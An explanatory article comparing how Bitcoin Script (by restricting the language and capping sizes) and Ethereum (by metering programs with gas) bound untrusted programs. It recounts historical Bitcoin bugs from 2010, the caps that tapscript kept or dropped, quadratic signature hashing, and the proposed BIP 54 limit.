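# Bitcoin Script and Ethereum gas: restricting the language or metering the program

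## Why shared computers must bound strangers' programs

Bitcoin and Ethereum are networks of computers that keep a shared record of who owns what, without a bank or a company in charge. Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, proposed electronic cash that people could send each other "without going through a financial institution", and the network started in 2009. Vitalik Buterin proposed Ethereum in late 2013 and described it in the *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014); the network opened in July 2015. On both networks, moving money can require running a small program. Anyone can write one, and thousands of other people's computers then have to run it.

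A stranger's program is *untrusted*, meaning that machines must run it even though its author may be careless or hostile. Bitcoin's programming language, Script, limits how long these programs run by having no loops and capping sizes. Ethereum accepts any program, charges each step against a prepaid budget of "gas", and stops the program when the gas runs out.

### Transactions, blocks and nodes

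A transaction is a signed instruction to change the record, such as a payment from one person to another. A block is a batch of transactions. Each block also carries a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the block before it, so nobody can alter an old transaction without redoing every block since. A node is a computer that checks every transaction and block for itself. According to *Block Chain*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer guide, each full node stores only blocks it has validated, and all full nodes apply the same "consensus rules". Bitcoin gets a new block roughly every ten minutes. Ethereum has a slot for one every 12 seconds (Boneh, *Ethereum*, Stanford lecture, 2025).

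To check a block, a node starts from the record left by the previous block and applies the new transactions in order. Buterin writes the procedure as S[i+1] = APPLY(S[i], TX[i]), where S is the record and TX the list of transactions. If any transaction fails, the block is invalid, so a node cannot postpone running a slow program. A program that takes a minute to run delays every node by a minute before it can accept the block. Blocks that spread slowly are also more likely to lose to a competing block, which wastes the work of whoever made them. Every node that joins the network in later years and validates the old blocks must also run the program.

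On Bitcoin, the sender's fee goes to the miner who puts the transaction into a block, while the other nodes do most of the processing and are paid nothing. They also can't count on senders to be sensible. Buterin lists "speculators, political enemies and crazies" among the people who might want to harm the network.

The limit on a program has to be a count that comes out the same on every machine, and it has to be one of the consensus rules. An ordinary server could use a timeout and kill anything that runs for more than two seconds, but a timeout would break a blockchain network. A fast node would finish the program and accept the block while a slow node timed out and rejected it, and the two would no longer agree on who owns what.

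Changing a consensus rule is awkward because some people will keep running the old software. If developers tighten a rule, upgraded nodes reject some blocks that used to be valid, but old nodes still accept every block the upgraded ones do. This is a soft fork, and the network stays together as long as upgraded miners have most of the mining power. If developers loosen a rule, old nodes reject some of the new blocks, and the chain can split permanently. This is a hard fork, and the guide's example is raising Bitcoin's block size above 1 MB. Developers can therefore fix a limit that is too loose more easily than one that is too tight.

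### Coins with locks, accounts with code

Bitcoin's record is a list of unspent coins. Each coin has an amount and a script that locks it, and whoever wants to spend the coin must supply data that satisfies the script, usually a signature. People spend coins whole. In Buterin's example, Alice owes Bob 11.7 bitcoins and has coins of 6, 4 and 2. She spends all three, creating a new coin of 11.7 for Bob and another of 0.3 for herself. A script can require more than one signature, such as any two out of three, but it only determines whether or not a single coin can be spent.

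Ethereum's record is a list of accounts, each with a balance. People control some accounts with private keys. Others are smart contracts, which hold a program and its stored data. When a transaction or another contract sends a message to a contract, the contract's code runs and can pay out the contract's money, update its data, or call other contracts. Boneh notes that since May 2025, code can also control a person's account.

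Four of Buterin's complaints about Script led to this heavier design. Script has no loops, so an author who wants to repeat a step must write it out each time. A signature scheme that Script does not already include would probably need 256 rounds of multiplication, all written out in the program. Script also has to release all of a coin or none of it. Suppose two people each put in $1,000 of bitcoin and agree that in 30 days one will get $1,000 worth at the new price and the other will get the rest. No script can divide the money that way. Buterin's workaround, which he calls very inefficient, is to hold the money as coins of 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on, and have a trusted party pick which coins go to whom.

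Scripts also keep no state, meaning data that survives from one transaction to the next. Boneh imagines a wallet of 100 coins whose owner wants to spend no more than 2 bitcoins a day. Each script controls only its own coin, so none can keep a running total. The last complaint is that scripts cannot read block data such as the timestamp or the previous block's hash, which gambling contracts could otherwise use as a possible source of randomness.

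Buterin was arguing for a rival system when he listed these complaints about Script, but Rosu still teaches the list in much the same form at the University of Illinois, in *Ethereum*. Some of the complaints are more serious than others. By Buterin's own count, only one of the contracts that Ethereum's designers had thought of needed a loop, and 26 copies of a single line could replace that loop. Script's users mostly lacked state and control over amounts, and a designer could add both to a language without loops. Buterin's reason for allowing loops anyway concerns what a host can find out about a program before running it.

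### What nobody can check in advance

A language is Turing-complete when its programs can express any computation, given unlimited time and memory. Some of those programs run forever. A shared computer cannot reliably screen them out before running them, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is, in the words of Quanta Magazine (2025), "no universal procedure" for telling which programs never stop, a task known as the halting problem.

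To prove this, suppose there were a checker that could always correctly determine whether a program stops. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

Rice (1953) showed in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that the problem extends beyond whether a program stops. For any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack, such as returning zero for every input, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

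These theorems rule out any single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but we can still prove things about particular programs, even a great many of them. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, settled whether each of 181,385,789 programs ever stops. These were Turing machines, a standard minimal model of a computer, with at most ten rules each. Automated methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs.

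Rice's theorem covers only properties that two programs must share if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs, as East Carolina University's *Rice's Theorem* explains. Whether a program's text contains a backward jump is not such a property, since an author can often write the same calculation with or without one. Whether a program finishes within a million steps is not one either, and anybody can check by running it for a million steps. Both questions are easy to answer, and the two ways of bounding untrusted programs depend on that.

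### Restricting the language or metering the program

*Language restriction* means leaving out of the language whatever would let programs run long or do harm. The host can then get a limit from the program's length alone:

running time ≤ f(length)

where f is some function that the designers can compute. If a language has no backward jumps and no calls, each instruction runs at most once, so a program of 500 instructions takes at most 500 steps. (The steps may still differ in how long they take.) No Turing-complete language has such an f, even for those of its programs that do stop. If one had, anybody could solve the halting problem: run the program for f(length) steps, and if it is still going, conclude that it will never stop.

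*Resource metering* means allowing any program, charging each step against a budget, and stopping the program when the budget is spent. The limit is then

running time ≤ budget × slowest time per unit of budget

If a program has a budget of a million units and no operation takes more than one microsecond per unit, the program can't run for more than a second. But if the designers have assigned one operation a hundredth of the units it should use, an attacker can write a program that does little else, and it will run for 100 seconds on the same budget. Assigning the right number of units on average doesn't prevent this, because the operation that takes the most time per unit determines the longest possible run. Every operation must also use some of the budget, or a loop of operations that used none would never end.

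Either limit has to be small as well as finite, because even a program proven to halt can run far longer than a node can wait. Among the machines that Blanchard and colleagues studied, which have five internal states, the longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can finish easily. With a sixth state, which allows two more rules, there is a machine that stops only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of exponents, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, and the height of the tower is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

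Programs without loops can also be slow, which is why Buterin thought restricting the language was a poor trade-off. For example, 51 contracts, C0 to C50, could be written so that C0 calls C1 twice, C1 calls C2 twice, and so on down to C50, which performs a single step. Each contract is tiny and has no loop, but one call to C0 makes C50 run 2<sup>50</sup> times, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At a billion steps a second, that would take 13 days.

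Buterin argued that a loop-free Ethereum would need the same step counting as a Turing-complete one, because miners could not reliably work out a contract's maximum number of steps in advance. If they labelled each contract with its maximum and added up the labels whenever one contract called another, they would have to forbid contracts from creating new ones as they run. A contract can also compute the address it is about to call, in which case nobody knows beforehand which label applies. Since the step counting would be needed anyway, Buterin asked, "in that case why not just let the protocol be Turing-complete?" The argument works well against a restricted language in which programs call each other freely, but it does not apply to Script, because a script cannot call another coin's script.

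In *Ethereum*, the formal specification known as the Yellow Paper, Wood calls Ethereum's virtual machine "quasi-Turing-complete". Its language can express any computation, including infinite loops, but gas limits how much of it a run can carry out.

### Memory, storage and other people's property

A host may want to bound memory as well as running time. Memory is the working space that a program uses while it runs and gives up when it ends. A limit on steps does not by itself limit memory, since a single instruction can refer to an address far beyond any the program has used so far. Wood therefore has Ethereum charge for memory separately, when a program first accesses new space.

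Permanent storage is a different burden because it outlasts the program. A contract can save a number in a fraction of a second, but every node must then keep it until a later transaction clears it, and the node's owner pays for the disk. The Yellow Paper therefore sets a much higher charge for filling an empty storage slot than for doing arithmetic, and gives a partial refund for clearing one. The stored data still grows. Boneh put the disk space for an Ethereum node at about 1.4 terabytes in October 2025, up from 1.1 a year earlier. Bitcoin has a milder version of the problem, since its nodes must keep a record of every unspent coin.

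The hardest thing to bound is what a program does to other people's property. Theft can take little time and gas. A token, for example, is a contract that keeps a table of balances, and Buterin shows that its payment code can be written in four lines. One of those lines checks that the sender has enough to pay. If the programmer forgets that line, the program uses less time and gas than the correct one and lets anybody spend tokens they do not have.

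Because Script is so narrow, a faulty script can lose the coin it locks or leave it stuck, but it cannot affect any other coin. An Ethereum contract may hold money for thousands of people and may call contracts written by strangers, so a mistake in one can empty another. Rice's theorem covers questions about a program's results, such as whether a contract ever pays somebody who has no claim to the money. A gas limit makes every run finite, so a checker could in principle try all possible inputs, but there are far too many. In practice, somebody has to examine each contract separately and try to prove that it pays the right people.

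## How Bitcoin Script limits programs, and why opcodes were disabled in 2010

A Bitcoin script is a short list of instructions that a node reads once, from beginning to end. The node keeps the data it is working on in a stack, where instructions add and remove items at the top. Some instructions push data onto the stack, and others work on what is already there, such as OP_DUP, which copies the top item. The coin can be spent if the script ends with a true value on top of the stack, but the transaction is invalid if any instruction fails.

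### An ordinary payment, step by step

For years the commonest way to lock a coin was "pay to public key hash". Suppose Alice pays Bob. Bob has a private key, which he uses to sign, and a public key, which lets anyone check his signatures. He gives Alice a 20-byte hash of the public key, and she locks the coin with this script:

`OP_DUP OP_HASH160 <Bob's hash> OP_EQUALVERIFY OP_CHECKSIG`

To spend the coin, Bob supplies a signature and his public key. The node pushes those two items and then runs Alice's script.

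| Instruction | What the node does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's signature | pushes it | signature |
| Bob's public key | pushes it | signature, key |
| OP_DUP | copies the top item | signature, key, key |
| OP_HASH160 | replaces the top item with its hash | signature, key, hash of key |
| Bob's hash | pushes the hash that Alice wrote down | signature, key, hash of key, Bob's hash |
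| OP_EQUALVERIFY | removes the top two items and fails if they differ | signature, key |
| OP_CHECKSIG | removes both items and checks the signature | true |

OP_EQUALVERIFY stops a thief from using another key, and OP_CHECKSIG stops a thief who knows Bob's public key but lacks the matching private key. The signature normally covers the recipients and amounts of the new transaction, so a stranger who copies it cannot redirect the money.

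Even a script this short can contain an expensive mistake. *The programming error that cost Mt Gox 2609 bitcoins* (Shirriff, 2014) describes how, in October 2011, the exchange Mt. Gox locked 2,609 bitcoins, then worth about $8,000, with scripts that nobody can ever satisfy. The exchange's software had left the hash empty, and no public key has an empty hash. Limits on running time would not prevent this mistake, because the faulty script runs as quickly as a correct one.

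### Why leaving out loops is not enough

Because Script has no backward jumps, each instruction runs at most once, even in a script that uses OP_IF to choose between two branches. For a script of n instructions,

running time ≤ n × time of the slowest instruction

This is a linear bound only if the slowest instruction's running time has a fixed limit, which requires caps on data. Hashing a million bytes takes far longer than hashing ten. OP_ROLL, which moves an item from deep in the stack to the top, has to shift every item that was above it, so its running time grows with the size of the stack.

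The usual illustration involves OP_CAT, an opcode that joins the top two items into one. Bitcoin had it until August 2010. Heilman and Sabouri (2023), in *OP_CAT in Tapscript*, give the example of a script that starts with a single byte and then repeats OP_DUP and OP_CAT 40 times. OP_DUP makes a second copy of the byte, and OP_CAT joins the copies into an item of 2 bytes. The next pair of opcodes turns that into 4 bytes, and the next into 8. After k pairs the item is 2<sup>k</sup> bytes long, so 40 pairs give

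2<sup>40</sup> = 1,099,511,627,776 bytes

or about 1.1 terabytes. The script itself is about 82 bytes long. Adding one more byte, for an opcode that hashes the result, would keep a node busy for another 37 minutes if it could hash 500 megabytes a second and somehow had the memory.

A cap on the number of instructions hardly helps here, because 200 instructions are enough for 100 doublings. Capping the size of each item stops the growth almost immediately. Under Bitcoin's current limit of 520 bytes, the ninth doubling would produce a 512-byte item and the tenth would fail.

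### The caps, and what tapscript changed

In *bip-tapscript resource limits*, Wuille (2019) examined what each of Script's caps protected, while developers were designing the version of Script that became tapscript. Most of the answers went into tapscript's specification, *Validation of Taproot Scripts* (Wuille, Nick and Towns, 2020), also known as Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP) 342. Tapscript came into use with the Taproot upgrade in 2021, but coins with older kinds of lock still follow the older rules.

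| What the rule caps | Older scripts | Tapscript |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a script | 10,000 bytes | no separate cap; the script must fit in a block |
| Operations, not counting pushes | 201 | no cap |
| Size of one stack item | 520 bytes | 520 bytes |
| Number of stack items | 1,000 | 1,000, now also at the start |
| Signature checks | 80,000 per block, by a weighted count | a budget for each input, based on its size |

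Nodes also apply tighter limits to the transactions they relay, such as 3,600 bytes for a script. These limits are only local policy, so a transaction that breaks them can still appear in a block, as the developer jgarzik pointed out in *Completely remove disabled opcodes; modify script tests accordingly* (2012), and nodes must be able to handle it.

Wuille's starting point was that a cap on the total work of a single script does little for the node. An attacker who reaches the cap can put another script into the same transaction, or the same block. The caps worth having are those that limit memory, or the time a node needs per byte of data. A block's size already has a limit, so

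worst-case validation time ≤ block size × slowest time per byte

This is much like the bound for resource metering, with bytes as the unit. Someone who wants the network to do more work has to use more block space and pay for it.

To find the slowest time per byte, Wuille filled blocks with the slowest scripts the proposed rules allow and timed them on one machine. A block full of OP_ROLL, working on a stack of 1,000 items, took about 4.3 seconds. A block full of signature checks took 3.8 seconds, and one full of hashes of 520-byte items took 3.6 seconds with hardware acceleration turned off. A block can hold 4 million weight units, and a byte of signatures or other unlocking data counts as one unit, so the slowest block took roughly a microsecond per unit. The three times are close enough that an attacker gains little by choosing one over another. The measurements don't cover coins under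 the older rules, where a signature check can involve hashing most of a large transaction again.

The OP_ROLL and hashing results depend on the two caps that tapscript keeps. Each OP_ROLL would take longer with a deeper stack, and each hash would take longer with bigger items. Memory was another reason to keep the caps. OP_3DUP, which copies the top three items, takes one byte of script but uses at least 120 bytes of memory in Bitcoin's software. Wuille estimated that without a cap on the number of items, a 4-megabyte script could use several gigabytes of memory. With both caps, the items can hold at most 1,000 × 520 bytes, or about half a megabyte, plus some overhead. Wuille knew of no use for items longer than 65 bytes, so the 520-byte cap restricted people very little.

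Tapscript removed the reason for the 10,000-byte cap on scripts. Under the older rules, checking a signature can require hashing the script, so longer scripts make each check slower. A tapscript signature covers a hash of the script that the node can calculate once in advance, so the time per check no longer depends on the script's length.

The cap of 201 operations limited the effect of an inefficiency in Bitcoin's software. Scripts can put one OP_IF inside another, and the software kept a list of the branches it was in. Before every instruction, it checked the whole list to decide whether to run or skip that instruction. The cap kept the list short. Without it, a 4-megabyte script could open two million OP_IFs and make a node check trillions of list entries. In 2017, Sergio Demian Lerner showed that software could keep track of the branches in constant time, however deeply they were nested.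 Once Bitcoin's software did this, there was no reason left for the cap.

The cap of 201 operations was also awkward to work with. An operation counts towards the cap even if the node skips it, but the keys in a multiple-signature check count only if the check runs, so whether a script is within the cap can depend on which branch the spender takes. Wuille and others encountered this problem while working on Miniscript, a system for composing scripts automatically.

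### A budget for signature checks

For signatures, tapscript replaced the cap with a budget. Each input (the part of a transaction that spends one coin) starts with

budget = 50 + size of its witness in bytes

where the witness is the data that unlocks the coin, including the script itself. Every signature check that the node carries out on a non-empty signature uses 50. If the budget falls below zero, the script fails.

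The budget should never affect honest users, because a signature and its public key take up 98 bytes, nearly twice what checking them uses. Even a signature that reuses a key takes 65. The budget is meant to limit scripts that check the same signature repeatedly. Two one-byte opcodes, OP_2DUP and OP_CHECKSIGVERIFY, are enough to copy a signature and key and check them again, so a 1,000-byte witness would have room for about 400 such checks. Its budget is 1,050, so the node does 21 and stops at the 22nd.

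This is resource metering in a language that otherwise relies on restriction. Each signature check deducts 50 from the budget because the older rules allowed 80,000 checks in a block of 4 million weight units, or one per 50 weight units. The initial 50 in the budget accounts for the space a transaction input takes up outside the witness. Wuille and colleagues preferred a budget to the old cap partly because the cap made miners track both size and signature checks when choosing transactions for a block. Miners can now ignore the checks in tapscripts, because any input that needs many of them has to be correspondingly large.

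The specification leaves hashing and OP_ROLL out of the budget because the limits on item size and stack size already keep them from taking more time per byte than signature checks do under the budget. Blocks full of these opcodes are about as slow to validate as blocks full of signature checks. This reasoning depends on the limits staying in place, so anyone who wanted to raise the 520-byte limit substantially would have to find another way to bound the time a hash takes.

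Some people regard the missing length cap as a defect. Bitcoin Wiki's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* lists it as a 2024 denial-of-service vulnerability, CVE-2024-34149. The entry marks it as not fixed in Bitcoin Core, the most widely used node software, but fixed in an alternative, Bitcoin Knots. Wuille and colleagues removed the cap on purpose, and their reasoning about running time looks sound, but storage is a separate concern. OrdinalsBot's *What the f*ck is OP_CAT?* credits the looser limits with allowing a 3.92-megabyte picture of a wizard into the blockchain.

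### Three bugs in two days

Bitcoin launched without the caps on item size and operations. Nakamoto added both within days of learning about a group of bugs in July 2010, when the network was about eighteen months old.

Developers discovered two of the bugs on 28 July and demonstrated them on the test network, a separate copy of Bitcoin whose coins are worthless. One involved OP_LSHIFT, which shifts a number to the left, as when 101 becomes 10100. On some machines, a transaction containing the opcode crashed the software (CVE-2010-5137). Shifting a number is harmless in itself, but the software did it incorrectly. Excluding loops from a language doesn't prevent such faults, because a single instruction can trigger them. According to Bitcoin Wiki, nobody used the bug on the main network, and version 0.3.5 fixed it.

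In *Restoration of disabled script (Tapleaf 0xC2)*, Russell and Moik (2026) propose bringing back the old opcodes with a computing budget. They attribute the same vulnerability to excessive computing time. Both accounts could be right, since a long enough shift produces an enormous number, but the Bitcoin Wiki mentions only the crash.

The other bug, CVE-2010-5141, let anyone spend anyone else's coins. *RFC* (2013), a message on the developers' mailing list, explains how. At the time, a node joined the spender's data and the owner's script together and ran them as one program. The spender's part was itself a script and could contain any opcode, including OP_RETURN, which then meant "stop here, and succeed if the top item is true". So a thief could supply

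`1 OP_RETURN`

as the unlocking data. The node pushed a 1, stopped, found a true value on top, and approved the payment. It never reached the part of the program that asked for a signature.

Every instruction here worked as defined. The flaw was that the language let the spender's half of the program decide the outcome for both halves. The theft took two instructions and almost no memory, so a cap on resources could not have prevented it. Disabling OP_RETURN in version 0.3.5 did help, but version 0.3.7, which BitMEX's *A complete history of Bitcoin's consensus forks* dates to 1 August, fixed the flaw more thoroughly. Since then, nodes have run the spender's script first and then the owner's script separately, passing along only the stack. OP_RETURN now makes a script fail.

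Gavin Andresen (2013), who had worked on the software with Nakamoto, later called this the "nastiest bug ever" and still disliked the opcode because of it. Bitcoin Wiki has no record of a theft on the main network. Nakamoto gave only a vague public warning on 29 July, writing in the forum post *ALERT Upgrade to 0.3.6* that "bogus transactions could be displayed as accepted" and asking people who could not upgrade to shut down their nodes. People who had just installed 0.3.5 had to upgrade again.

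On the same day, developers noticed that block 71036 on the main network contained several transactions with many OP_CHECKSIG instructions (CVE-2010-5138). Each instruction takes one byte but makes every node do a relatively slow signature check. An ordinary payment needs only one check, but the rules didn't limit how many a script could require. The flaw was this missing limit, since the software and the opcode both worked as intended. Of the three bugs, this was the only one somebody had tried on the main network, though the damage was limited to wasted work.

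The caps followed quickly. OrdinalsBot traces them through the software's history: on 29 July Nakamoto limited stack items to 5,000 bytes, and on 31 July added a limit on operations with this line:

`if (opcode > OP_16 && nOpCount++ > 200) return false;`

OP_16 is the last of the opcodes that push constants, so the line counts only the opcodes after it. The check compares the count with 200 before adding one, so the limit is actually 201: the 201st operation passes and the 202nd fails. In September, version 0.3.12 added a limit of 20,000 signature operations per block. BitMEX notes that this limit was implemented incorrectly, and that the mistake is still in the rules and correcting it could make nodes disagree about which blocks are valid.

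### The 184 billion bitcoins

On 15 August 2010, somebody created more than 184 billion bitcoins in a single transaction, in block 74638. Bitcoin is supposed to have no more than 21 million. Script was not involved in the incident, though explanations of why its opcodes were disabled often mention it.

Bitcoin's software stores amounts as 64-bit integers in units of a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin, so the largest amount it can store is about 92.2 billion bitcoins. The transaction paid out two amounts just below that maximum. When the software added them, the total was too big to store and wrapped around to a negative number, as lfm reported on the Bitcoin forum in *overflow bug SERIOUS*. The exact amounts give a total of −0.01 bitcoins. The transaction had spent a coin of 0.5, so its input exceeded this total by 0.51, which the software treated as a fee. The miner's reward for the block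 was 50.51 bitcoins, the usual 50 plus that fee.

Both of the new coins had an ordinary pay-to-public-key-hash lock. The faulty addition was in the code that checks a transaction's amounts, which runs outside Script, so a more restricted scripting language would not have prevented the bug. Nakamoto published a fix, version 0.3.10, about five hours later. Nodes that had not upgraded kept extending the bad chain for a while, but the corrected chain overtook it at block 74691, and the 184 billion bitcoins disappeared from the record.

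### Why the opcodes went

Around the same time, Nakamoto disabled 15 opcodes in a commit (a recorded change to the software) described as "misc changes". OP_CAT, OP_SUBSTR, OP_LEFT and OP_RIGHT joined or cut up data. OP_INVERT, OP_AND, OP_OR and OP_XOR worked on individual bits, and OP_LSHIFT and OP_RSHIFT shifted them. OP_2MUL, OP_2DIV, OP_MUL, OP_DIV and OP_MOD multiplied and divided. The same commit reduced the size limit for stack items to 520 bytes.

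That makes fifteen opcodes. BitMEX also counts fifteen, and Russell and Moik list fifteen by name. Heilman and Sabouri count sixteen but do not list them.

The accounts also differ on the date, though the evidence best fits the middle of August. BitMEX puts the change in version 0.3.10, on 15 August. Heilman and Sabouri date the commit to 25 August, which would be too late for that release. OrdinalsBot gives 31 July, but also places the change two weeks after the operation cap of 31 July, which would mean mid-August. Russell and Moik name version 0.3.1, but that version was already in testing on 19 July, before anybody had reported the bugs.

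If version 0.3.10 disabled the opcodes, that would help explain why people connect the disabling with the overflow, which the same release fixed. BSV Blockchain's *The 2010 Restrictions* presents the disabling as a broader response to the 184 billion bitcoins the overflow created. *Major Flaw Discovered* confuses the events differently, by linking those coins to Nakamoto's alert of 29 July, which came more than two weeks before anyone created them.

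Heilman and Sabouri call the better-known explanation, that OP_CAT was disabled because of the terabyte script, folklore. They reproduce the old code, which shows that the 5,000-byte cap was already in place when Nakamoto disabled the opcode. Twelve pairs of OP_DUP and OP_CAT would have produced an item of 4,096 bytes, and the thirteenth pair would have failed. The old code joined the two items before checking the size, so it could briefly hold up to 10,000 bytes, which is still too little to be a problem. An early draft of their proposal gave the terabyte script as the reason for the removal, until another developer pointed out the earlier cap.

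The terabyte explanation is also hard to reconcile with the list of disabled opcodes. Only OP_CAT, OP_LSHIFT, OP_MUL and OP_2MUL can produce something longer than the data they start with. A worry about runaway memory would not have been a reason to remove the other eleven, such as OP_LEFT, which only shortens an item.

Nakamoto left no explanation in the code, so the motive is uncertain. The Bitcoin Wiki's account seems the most likely. It says that after the July bugs, Nakamoto disabled many unused opcodes "for safety". One opcode had crashed the software and another had allowed theft. Attackers could search the others for more bugs, and there was hardly anyone to review them. Removing them gave the developers less code to get right, but did not make a script's maximum running time easier to calculate, since none of them could loop.

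### Getting OP_CAT back

Nakamoto disabled the opcodes so strictly that a script containing one is invalid even if the opcode sits in a branch that the node skips. In May 2013 Andresen deleted the unused code behind them because volunteers kept submitting corrections to it. He wrote in *Remove implementation of disabled opcodes* (2013) that re-enabling the opcodes would take a hard fork, since old nodes would reject any block that used them.

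Tapscript offers a way around this. It reserves opcodes with names like OP_SUCCESS126, and any tapscript that contains one succeeds automatically, whatever else is in it. Developers can later give such an opcode a real meaning. Scripts that used to pass may then fail, but no script that used to fail will pass, so a soft fork is enough. Wuille and colleagues discuss the worrying resemblance to the old OP_RETURN. A thief could add OP_RETURN while spending somebody else's coin, but only the coin's owner can choose to lock it with a script that contains OP_SUCCESS126.

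Heilman and Sabouri's BIP 347 would turn OP_SUCCESS126 back into OP_CAT, which was opcode 126 in the original software. OP_CAT would fail if the joined item exceeded 520 bytes, and this time the software would check the size before joining. The proposal leaves the other caps unchanged and takes no position on whether 520 bytes is the right limit.

A cap on size therefore deals with the doubling problem, but OP_CAT would considerably widen what scripts can do. A script could check a hash tree, in which one short hash stands for a long list of items. A transaction of less than a kilobyte could then let any of about 4.3 billion public keys take part in approving a payment. OP_CAT would also make it possible to build vaults, which limit where a coin can go next, so that somebody who steals the key still can't take the money. Scripts today cannot directly inspect where the money is going. An opcode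 that joins two pieces of data would be enough to change that, which suggests how hard it is to predict what a restricted language rules out. Heilman and Sabouri also mention ColliderScript, a 2024 technique that lets tapscript do arbitrary calculations on long items without OP_CAT, though it requires an extremely large amount of computation.

BIP 347 has had the status "Complete" since 1 March 2026, which means that the specification is finished, not that the network has adopted it. BIP 342, by comparison, has the status "Deployed". Until a soft fork activates OP_CAT, anybody can spend coins locked by a tapscript that contains opcode 126.

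## Bitcoin transactions that terminate but take minutes to check

The slowest tapscript block that Wuille could build took about four seconds to check. Coins with older kinds of lock follow older rules, and a block that spends them can take minutes to check, or over an hour on a weak machine. Every script in such a block terminates and stays within Script's limits. The node spends the time checking signatures, because under the older rules the work of each check depends on the size of the transaction that contains it.

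### Twice the inputs, four times the work

A signature covers the transaction it belongs to. To check one under the older rules, a node copies the transaction, removes the unlocking data from every input, inserts the locking script of the coin being spent, and hashes the result. The script goes in a different place for each input, so the node has to hash a new copy each time.

Each emptied input takes up 41 bytes of the copy: 36 to identify the coin, 4 for a sequence number and 1 for the length of the missing data. In an ordinary payment to one recipient, everything else comes to about 75 bytes. If there are n inputs with one signature each, the node hashes

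n × (41n + 75) = 41n² + 75n bytes

For large n the first term is nearly the whole total, so doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the hashing. The table assumes about 180 bytes per input in the transaction itself.

| Inputs | Size of transaction | Hashed per signature | Hashed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 180,000 bytes | 41,075 bytes | 41 million bytes |
| 2,000 | 360,000 bytes | 82,075 bytes | 164 million bytes |
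| 4,000 | 720,000 bytes | 164,075 bytes | 656 million bytes |
| 5,569 | 1 million bytes | 228,404 bytes | 1,272 million bytes |

Spending the 4,000 coins in four separate transactions instead of one takes up practically the same block space, but the node hashes only a quarter as much data, about 164 million bytes in total.

For tapscript, Wuille could bound the time to check a block by multiplying the block size by the slowest time per byte. For these transactions, the time per byte grows with the size of the transaction, so the only bound comes from the largest transaction that fits in a block. The old limit on signature checks per block doesn't help much, because it doesn't restrict how many bytes the node hashes for each check.

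### The warning of 2013 and the transaction of 2015

In January 2013, Sergio Demian Lerner warned on the Bitcoin forum that an attacker could build a transaction that takes at least three minutes to verify. The vulnerability is listed as CVE-2013-2292. Nodes do not relay such unusual transactions, so an attacker would have needed a miner's cooperation, but any miner could put one in a block.

The mining pool F2Pool produced a milder case in July 2015, apparently without meaning any harm. It swept up thousands of tiny coins that spammers had sent to addresses with guessable keys, using a single transaction of 999,657 bytes with 5,569 inputs (the last row of the table). Nodes had to hash about 1.27 billion bytes and took around 25 seconds to check it, compared with about two seconds for a normal full block. Even at 200 megabytes a second, the hashing would have taken only six or seven seconds,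 so the software must have spent much of the time on other steps, such as copying the transaction thousands of times. Better software could reduce the time spent on those steps, but the hashing would still grow with the square of the number of inputs.

BIP 143, by Johnson Lau and Wuille, removed the effect for newer kinds of lock. It came into use with the Segregated Witness soft fork in August 2017. For each transaction, a node now hashes the parts common to all the signatures only once: the list of coins being spent, their sequence numbers, and the payments going out. Each signature then covers those three short hashes and the details of its own input. For a common single-signature payment, that is 182 bytes, regardless of the number of other inputs. A transaction with 5,569 such inputs needs about 1.2 million bytes of hashing, roughly a thousandth of the amount F2Pool's transaction needed.

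The old locks kept the old hashing method because a signature made for the old hash does not match the new one, so switching would have invalidated transactions that people had already signed. Nodes running older software would also have rejected the new signatures, so the change would have required a hard fork. People can still create and spend coins that use the old locks, which lets an attacker avoid the faster checking that BIP 143 introduced.

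### A limit of 2,500

*BIP 54* (Poinsot and Corallo, 2024), also called the Consensus Cleanup, estimates that specially built blocks take from a few minutes to more than an hour to check on weaker devices. It proposes a single soft fork to fix this and three unrelated flaws.

Miners have a motive to make blocks that are slow to check. The miner who makes one starts on the next block immediately, while competitors keep working on top of the previous block until they finish checking. With blocks about ten minutes apart, each minute of checking puts roughly a tenth of a competitor's work at risk.

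BIP 54 would make a transaction invalid if its older-style inputs contain more than 2,500 signature operations in total. An opcode that checks one signature counts as 1. An opcode that checks several signatures counts as the number of public keys if that number appears immediately before the opcode and is at most 16. Otherwise it counts as 20. A node can add these up without running the scripts, so the total includes checks in branches that will be skipped.

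Poinsot, writing as darosior (2026), points out in *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation* that the existing limit for blocks counts the checks in a coin's locking script when somebody creates the coin, although nodes run the script only when somebody spends the coin. BIP 54 counts them in the spending transaction instead.

The limit restores a ceiling on work per byte. If the coins have ordinary short locking scripts, a transaction of s bytes can make a node hash at most about 2,500 × s bytes, so a block can require at most about 2,500 times its own size in hashing, however the miner divides it into transactions. Specially prepared coins can still require more hashing than this, so Poinsot also measured the effect directly.

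According to Poinsot and Corallo, the worst-case validation time falls by a factor of 40. They chose 2,500 as the lowest limit that keeps every reasonable standard transaction valid, where "standard" means that nodes will relay it. A demanding but reasonable transaction might spend coins locked to any one of 15 keys. Each input counts as 15 toward the limit and takes up about 630 bytes. Nodes relay transactions of up to 100,000 bytes, which leaves room for about 158 of these inputs, for a total count of 2,370. To exceed 2,500 within the size limit, someone would have to write scripts that repeat signature checks only to slow down validation.

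F2Pool's 2015 transaction would have been invalid under this rule. It was not an attack, but it was too large for nodes to relay, so it falls outside Poinsot and Corallo's test. F2Pool would have had to split it into three transactions, which would also have cut the total hashing to about a third.

The factor of 40 doesn't appear in every measurement. When Corallo asked for times instead of ratios, Poinsot (2025) reported in *Update on the Great Consensus Cleanup Revival* that the worst block took 120 seconds under the current rules and 10 seconds with the limit, a 12-fold reduction, on a fairly recent laptop using 15 threads. Poinsot did not explain why the two figures differ.

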